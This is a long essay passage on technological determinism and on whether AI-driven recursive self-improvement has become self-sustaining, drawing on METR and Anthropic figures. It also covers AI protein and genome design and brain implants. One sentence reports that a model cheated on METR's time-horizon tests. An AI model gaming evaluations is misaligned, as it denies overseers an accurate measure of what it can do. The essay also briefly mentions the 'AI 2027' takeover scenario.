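Kelly calls the interconnected system of technology the "technium". In his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, he argued that it has tendencies of its own, somewhat as evolution does, and he relied heavily on simultaneous invention as evidence. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries.

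This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 15 percent chance of making a certain invention within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96 percent. If one laboratory refuses on principle, the chance is still about 95 percent.

But the calculation assumes that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. A law, a lack of money or a shared moral objection could stop all twenty at once. People who invent the same thing at about the same time have also usually read the same journals and hope to sell to the same customers, so the coincidence may be better evidence of their shared circumstances than of a direction in technology itself. Even if many people invent something, it may not be widely used.

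Kelly also argues from trends. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, he describes how, in 1953, the US Air Force plotted the speed record for aircraft, which had risen from 6.8 kilometres an hour in 1903 to 1,215. When extended, the curve implied that a vehicle would reach orbital speed within four years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Kelly thinks such trends can't just be self-fulfilling prophecies, because many begin before anyone notices them, and he makes the same argument about computer chips.

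The biologist Jerry Coyne objected that evolution is a poor model for a fixed course because it depends heavily on chance. Zimmerman (2026), who repeats the objection in *Palladium*, accepts that inventions build on one another but says that people still decide which ones to pursue. *Technological inevitability* (2008) gives the water-mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder as examples of technologies that never reached their full potential. Betamax is the weaker example, because VHS did the same job and video recorders became common in homes anyway. Chance can determine which design succeeds even when the general idea would have succeeded regardless.

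### Hughes and the weight of old investments

Hughes, who studied how electric power networks grew, put the two sides of the argument in sequence. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires specialised engineers, factories, laws and customers, and these shape the society around it. He called the result "technological momentum". His essay on the subject appeared with Heilbroner's article in a collection of thirteen, Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*

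One of Hughes's examples was the German chemical company BASF. Before and during the First World War, it became expert at making ammonia at high pressure. Afterwards it needed a use for its engineers and equipment, so it used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil. By 1933, when BASF was part of the chemical combine IG Farben, the company wanted a guaranteed market, and the new Nazi government provided one. Hughes thought that momentum helped to draw the company into the deal. This could happen without its managers believing that synthetic petrol was inevitable, as long as they disliked writing off what they had built.

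Suppose that, per unit of electricity, an old design of power station and a better one both cost 4 to build, but the old one costs 6 to run and the better one costs 5. A company starting afresh would choose the better design, at a total of 9 instead of 10. A company that owns an old station has already spent the 4 to build it, so it compares 6 with 9 and sensibly keeps the worse design.

A system can lose its momentum when it becomes too expensive to keep. Dafoe cites Hughes's example of Britain, where small local power companies suited a tradition of local government but were expensive. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War, but Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926 and much of it was working by the mid-1930s, so cost seems to have mattered more than the war.

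### Dafoe on competition

Dafoe set out his theory in a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism", and explained it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. He had studied in a department at Cornell University whose scholars dismissed determinism as a straw man. When they examined the history of an invention closely, they found people with interests and ideas, and no "machine in the room". But scholars who compared whole centuries saw regular trends that nobody seemed to have chosen.

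Dafoe thinks both groups may be right about what they study. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some can show that wind and falling rocks disturb the water, and they dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises when the moon is overhead, because he can't explain how. His pattern is real, but he still needs a mechanism. For technology, Dafoe proposes military and economic competition:

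1. A new technology appears, and each society is free to ignore it.
2. One society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger.
3. Its neighbours now have to trade with it, compete with it or defend themselves against it.
4. They adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the societies that have.
5. Eventually most of the surviving societies use it, whether or not anyone wanted this result.

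A well-known argument against determinism is that technology opens a door but does not make anyone go through it. Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

The argument depends on how much faster adopters' resources grow, as a simple model illustrates. Let x be the share of the world's resources that belongs to societies with the technology, and let s be how much faster their resources grow than everyone else's. Then dx/dt = s x(1 − x), which again gives an S-curve. If adopters start with a tenth of all resources and grow two percentage points a year faster, they own half after about 110 years and nine tenths after about 220. If their advantage is only a tenth of a percentage point a year, they take about 2,200 years to reach half.

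So competition constrains societies strongly only when a technology brings a large advantage. In the model, there is no competitive pressure when s is zero. Rivals could make s zero by agreeing on penalties that cancel the advantage, provided they can enforce them.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gun-making under central control and kept most foreigners out. Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones, though Dafoe exaggerates in saying that Japan lost the technology altogether, since domains kept stocks of guns and farmers used them against animals. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could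 about Western industry.

The case shows that a society can refuse a powerful technology for two centuries and then lose the ability to refuse. But Japan had unusual advantages, because it was an island and its rulers had already subdued their domestic rivals. Dafoe picked the case for its clarity and admits that most others are much less clear.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among competing states than when a few states dominated. This supports Dafoe's mechanism. It also means that the pressure varies with world politics and isn't a fixed property of the machines.

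Societies seldom wait for defeat, because their leaders imagine what would happen if they fell behind and act on that. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and compares it to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. The difficulty for his argument is that such a test is useful only if it resembles real conditions. Leaders who misjudge their rivals may race when nothing forces them to, as the Americans did when they feared a German atomic bomb. Dafoe grants that, where people have internalised a threat, a critic can "equally say" that ideology is driving them.

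Competition is therefore a complete answer to Lanier only where refusing a technology really does lead to ruin. Where people merely expect ruin, their belief helps drive adoption, and Lanier's argument may apply. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined in modern times.

Critics complain that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where they can succeed, or they will waste their effort where the system resists change. He directs work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build AGI. His employer benefits if people think the race is hard to stop, but he developed the theory as a student, years before he took the job.

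### Those who welcome the process

A few writers agree that believing in the machine future helps bring it about, and recommend the belief for that reason. The philosopher Nick Land worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that makes itself real. Land later described it as "the experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". A favourite example is "cyberspace", which William Gibson invented for his fiction in the early 1980s and engineers and investors then tried to build.

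Land combined this with a view of capitalism as a process in which markets and machines accelerate each other until they escape human control. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he predicted that nothing human would survive the near future.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is more cheerful. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters argue that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, that civilisation and AI continue this trend, and that people should speed it up instead of resisting it. The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a larger audience with his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named Land, Kelly and Kurzweil among its "patron saints".

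People who knowingly spread a hyperstition understand that they are helping to cause the outcome, so it does not quite fit Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is closer to a recruitment campaign. If such a campaign affects the outcome, a campaign against the process might too.

A process can also succeed without being good. Dafoe notes that the spread of farming probably made the median person less healthy for thousands of years. If farming societies displaced their neighbours anyway, as his theory suggests, competition can spread a way of life that most people would have had reason to refuse.

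### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

People sometimes give up working technologies, and have done so for quite different reasons with human reproductive cloning, supersonic airliners and nuclear power. Competition and momentum are therefore not irresistible.

After Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and there is still no convincing evidence that anyone has done it. The technique remains unreliable. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two living infants. More importantly, a country gains almost nothing by cloning people, so s is close to zero.

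The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke such a rule by editing the genes of twins as embryos, and he announced their birth in 2018. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Other countries did not rush to catch up.

Supersonic airliners failed mainly because they cost too much. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's project, although its supporters warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market. Vinge likewise argues that someone else will get there first. Britain and France did put Concorde into service in 1976, but the United States lost very little by stopping, because only the two countries' national airlines bought the plane, and it flew its last passengers in 2003.

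Concorde also shows momentum. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 that gave neither a way to withdraw. When a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, it found that leaving might cost as much as continuing. Most airliners now fly no faster than those of the 1960s, so an airline that relied on the speed curve that worked so well for the Air Force would have been badly wrong. Interest in civil supersonic flight has since revived, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on it over land.

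Nuclear power is the hardest of the three cases for Dafoe, because it was useful, established and expensive to abandon. Technology and Society notes that by the 1970s, dread of new technologies sometimes turned into support for bans, especially on nuclear power. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in a 1978 referendum not to switch it on. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Both countries could burn other fuels or buy electricity from their neighbours, so refusal was costly but not ruinous. France kept its reactors, but it did not force Austria to open Zwentendorf the way Perry forced Japan to open its ports. Such decisions don't always last, however, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power.

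### How far AI resembles them

AI differs from these technologies mainly in how many advantages it may offer at once. An airline could do without Concorde, but a system that writes software, speeds up research and helps to plan military operations might strengthen almost every part of an economy or an army. If improvements in AI also speed up further improvements, a country that waited might find it steadily harder to catch up. A trained model is also easy to copy, whereas each new reactor takes years to build. Abandoning AI altogether would be much harder for governments than abandoning nuclear power was for Austria.

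But people gave up only parts of aviation and reproductive medicine. They ended supersonic passenger flights and kept ordinary jets, and they prohibited cloning while fertility clinics went on using IVF. The slower pace that Amodei called for in 2026 would also limit only particular work and leave most existing AI in use.

Building the most powerful systems is also more like building a reactor than writing ordinary software. It takes a lot of money, huge buildings full of specialised chips, and enough electricity to supply a city. Only a few companies can do it, and the work is hard to hide, so limits on building new systems are more practical than limits on using existing ones.

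The value of being first is as uncertain for AI as it was for supersonic flight. In 1971, Boeing's supporters correctly predicted that foreigners would build a supersonic airliner, but misjudged what it would be worth. The first self-improving machine could be worth vastly more than Concorde, but nobody can check that before the race to build it begins.

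## Has the feedback become self-sustaining?

People have often said when a self-improving machine would arrive, and some of their dates have passed.

| Who | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier in 2000, reporting the believers' view | A "criticality" in about 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil in 2001 | $1,000 of hardware matches the brain in 2020 | Wrong by his own estimate of the brain |
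| Vinge in 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil in 2001 | Detailed models of all the brain's regions by about 2031 | Far behind |
| Kurzweil, repeatedly | An AI that can do everything any person can by 2029 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, repeatedly | People a billion times more intelligent by 2045 | Too early to judge |

Lanier attached no test to the 2020 date, and Kurzweil said it was never his. The date was still wrong on any reasonable reading. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of that year, wrote fluent paragraphs but could not have designed its successor.

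Kurzweil's hardware date is easier to check because he estimated the brain's speed, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2020 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card that did about 30 trillion calculations a second at ordinary precision, so a thousand dollars bought less than a four-hundredth of the brain's speed by his estimate. But nobody knows how to measure the brain's speed, and Moravec's estimate was about two hundred times lower than Kurzweil's. By Moravec's estimate, the hardware was almost fast enough.

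His forecast about brain models has five years left and looks very unlikely to come true. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still a long way from a working model of what each region does.

Vinge also said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended a few years ago, as the newsletter Telling the Future points out. The same newsletter mentions OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If the proof is right, a machine has done something no mathematician had managed. But Vinge meant minds that were better than people's in general, and present systems are still worse than people at some ordinary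 parts of research.

At least one prediction for 2029 can be tested exactly. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict version of Turing's conversation test by 2029. Three judges each spend two hours questioning the machine and two hours questioning each of three people, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. Kurzweil could win this bet and still be wrong about an AI that does everything a person can, since a machine that converses well may be bad at surgery or science.

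Kurzweil's general record looks very different depending on who grades it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86 percent as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for the same year, and only about 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong repeated the exercise with predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil's predictions tend to be more accurate about what a technology will be able to do than about how people will use it. For example, he expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009. Dictation software existed by then, but nearly everyone still typed.

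### Time horizons

Since a critical point concerns how strongly improvement feeds on itself, recent measurements of AI are better evidence than old dates. The most widely quoted come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

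p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon". It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, in hours of human work, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for public models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

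By spring 2026 METR had few tasks long enough to measure the models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

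A 16-hour horizon is also less dependable than it sounds, because it means the model succeeds at only about half of tasks that long. At a success rate of 80 percent, Mythos Preview's horizon fell to about four hours, a drop that corresponds to a b of 1. If the same curve holds for easier tasks, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A straight line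 on METR's chart may hide periods when AI improved faster or more slowly.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer or more open-ended than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are small samples of judgement, but designing useful tests is a normal part of AI research, so the weakness bears directly on whether machines could do that research alone.

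### The capability index and the laboratories' own figures

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, and the index can keep rising after models have mastered any particular test. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a particular amount of work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

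Companies publish figures that seem more relevant to whether the feedback is self-sustaining. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress, because a program can be long and trivial, and writing code may never have been the slowest part of the work.

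Anthropic therefore tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and by those ratings the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Even if accurate, these figures don't measure how much faster the next model would make the work.

Spending is harder to exaggerate. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth having, though companies also spend heavily on experiments.

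### An estimate of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the loop itself. These nine economists ask whether AI could make its own progress accelerate while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and their condition for it amounts to a feedback factor, r, above 1. They break the loop into three links:

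1. A better model adds to research effort.
2. Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing.
3. Greater efficiency makes the next model better.

They estimate the middle link by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so 1 percent more effort seems to produce 1 percent more efficiency. For the last link, they use past models to estimate that 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain in the index increases research effort by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.065) or more.

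The economists had almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, between better models and research effort. As a rough check, they used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. AI's effect on programming was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so that gain came over the 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8. This is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. On that estimate, each point of improvement leads to about 0.56 of a further point (r = 0.56). Feedback would then eventually multiply improvements from outside the loop by about 2.3, but progress would still fade without them.

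Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make r lower. They also expect r to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over a year and a half may understate how much the latest point helps.

The result is very sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. The economists list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of tripling. If that is right and the other numbers hold, 1 percent more effort raises efficiency by about 2.1 percent, and r is about 1.2, above the critical point. If efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, r is about 0.47. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining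 is therefore tentative, because the data are poor.

The economists' model gives a more reassuring answer when the effect is estimated from spending. If AI workers add to research roughly in proportion to what a company spends on running them, the effect of one index point equals γ times that spending's share of the research budget, where γ measures how valuable a better AI is compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and on the lowest estimate even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. OpenAI has said that the fraction of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but it could have started from almost nothing.

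### Computing power, experiments and human judgement

r may also fall after it has risen, because machines speed up some parts of research much more than others. AI can propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but somebody still has to find out which of them work. In AI this usually means training many models. By one estimate, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and experiments took most of the rest.

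Waiting for experimental results could hold research back, much as the slow disk connection held back Lanier's laptop. Researchers could run more experiments at once, but they would need more chips. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, but attempts to estimate this effect from companies' past spending have been inconclusive.

Better algorithms may be useless without more computing power. There is evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, even very good new methods would go unused until someone built enough data centres. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference between large and small models, that researchers concentrated on methods for large models because they expected ever more chips. If the supply of new chips stopped, researchers or machines might find methods that made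 better use of existing chips.

Some improvements also soon reach a limit. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Progress looks explosive for the first few months, but then almost all the remaining cost comes from the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an AI to a robot that helps to pick apples. It can quickly clear the low branches, but its speed there is little evidence of how well it will pick the higher ones.

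People may turn out to be the scarcest input. Choosing a promising line of research is much harder for a model to practise than mathematics or programming, because the results may take months and there may be no agreed way to score them. If only experienced researchers can tell which of a thousand machine-written proposals deserve an experiment, their reading speed limits the process. METR found that its staff could use none of the tests AI designed, which suggests that this limit still matters.

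Cunningham and colleagues don't consider the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. They think an acceleration could stay narrow, at least for a while, producing dramatic progress in mathematics and programming but little in work that is hard to check. Local opposition could also slow the supply of computing power. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

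### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had produced a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the confidential version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

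METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and in November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

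The figure depends on METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from catching up with its rivals.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of it. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents without increasing its training computing any faster.

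Even if METR is right, a doubled pace doesn't mean that r has reached 1. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI contributed 0.72 of the 1.9, or about two fifths. In the simple model, r equals AI's share of all improvement, so r would be about 0.4, or somewhat higher because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. That is below the critical point and close to what Cunningham and colleagues calculated by other means. But r may have risen since, and future progress depends on how much the next improvement adds.

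The most worrying number is one of the least reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best unreleased model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, their figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. If research effort had really doubled between the two, the feedback loop would pass the economists' 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model was less than about five index points better.

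It probably hadn't doubled. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without help. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and cited research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. An engineer who programs twelve times faster may also spend the time saved waiting for experiments.

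METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the following twelve months. Its researchers were not confident about this, because their view changed several times as Anthropic showed them more. They also found that most of the acceleration still came from AI assisting people, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

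Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but everyone else has to rely on the judgement of the few people who saw the data.

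### Naam's figures from real work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures published by OpenAI and Google on tasks their own researchers gave to AI. The horizon, meaning the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent success, was about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Projecting from capability scores gives horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

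Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the code may finish the same job up to ten times faster. That explains at most a factor of 10, but the gap is a factor of 33. The rest is probably because real work involves vague goals, half-documented systems and results that no program can mark as right or wrong.

Believers can answer that a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if the real-work horizon doubled every four months, it would reach today's projections in less than two years. Naam replies that the horizon isn't growing that fast. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than either the projections or the "AI 2027" scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid takeover by AI research systems, so the gap is widening. But five months at one company is a short record, and researchers may hand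 over harder tasks as their tools improve, which would keep the measured horizon down.

His evidence is strong against the claim that AI can already carry out long research projects by itself, but much weaker against METR's estimate for Anthropic. A researcher who delegates fifty short tasks a day could work much faster, even if the AI needs checking every fifteen minutes. An AI with a short horizon could therefore still raise r substantially, as long as people have time to check its work.

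### What forecasters expect

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the danger is very close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

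These dates are for automation, which doesn't by itself imply a critical point. The extrapolations also depend on Claude taking over the last tasks, which require the most judgement, as quickly as it took over programming, and METR's tests in November give little reason to expect that.

Some people who believe in an intelligence explosion have given cautious estimates of the speed-up so far. In an undated comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", estimated the overall gain from the systems of the time at less than 50 percent, because AI could do only parts of the research. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was too low if METR is right about Anthropic.

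Forecasters with no particular attachment to the idea were more doubtful. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of "effective compute", which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so they would probably give higher numbers now. But that acceleration was a doubling at one company, and the same index shows only a 1.4-fold gain for the whole industry's models. Both are still some way short of the tripling the forecasters were asked about.

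## How far computing and biology have merged

The merger of biology with computing, which Lanier included in his sixth belief, is a separate forecast from machine self-improvement, because machines could learn to improve themselves without anyone having learned to redesign a living cell. The forecast combines three claims, some of which could prove true and others false: that computers will read and design biology, that people will join machines to their brains, and that living matter will become as easy to reprogram as software.

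### Reading and designing biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that experimenters had not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape in four steps:

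1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with one at position 85, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one of them would spoil the fit.
3. A neural network uses these hints to estimate how every pair of amino acids is related, then adjusts the estimates until they agree. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
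4. The network places the amino acids in three dimensions, feeds the result back in several times to refine it, and attaches a confidence score to each part.

DeepMind and its partners have since published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confused collecting biological data with understanding biology. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, because it turned data into useful predictions without anyone first understanding in detail how proteins fold.

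Other programs write new biological sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA. It learned to predict the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. In 2025 researchers at the institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA, trained the models further on its relatives, and generated thousands of candidates. They built about 300 in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

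This is a real example of computers designing something close to a living organism, but the researchers had to build about 19 genomes for each one that worked. Suppose a genome twice as long behaved like two such pieces, each with an independent 1 in 19 chance of working. Only one design in 361 would succeed, and with three pieces, only one in about 6,900. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* is more than 800 times as long as the virus's. Engineers could improve these odds by testing the pieces separately, but that would require more experiments.

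Experiments slow drug design even more. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein in a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that attacks it. Choosing the molecule took about 18 months. More than four years later, the company published full results from a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found with older simulation software, has got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that it had succeeded in two large late-stage trials.

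About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI made design instantaneous, it might save a few years per drug, but if it doubled the success rate, companies would need half as many trial programmes for each approved drug. There is little sign so far of such an improvement in the success rate. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials of AI-discovered molecules and found that the molecules did unusually well in first-stage safety tests. In the second stage, where researchers begin to learn whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the usual rate.

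Computers can already interpret biological data very well and design single proteins and tiny genomes. Their designs of anything larger, or for use in the human body, are still guesses that need testing.

### Joining machines to brains

Surgeons have connected electronics to people's nervous systems for decades. They have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses in the auditory nerve. If these implants count as a merger of computing and biology, it happened long ago. Brain-computer interfaces are closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, because they read brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine.

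The best-known maker of brain implants is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its robot sews threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. In July 2024 Musk predicted about a thousand recipients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. The company had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it begin a "pivotal" trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial will test whether the implant is safe and whether it makes people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, more independent, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant remains experimental, according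 to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

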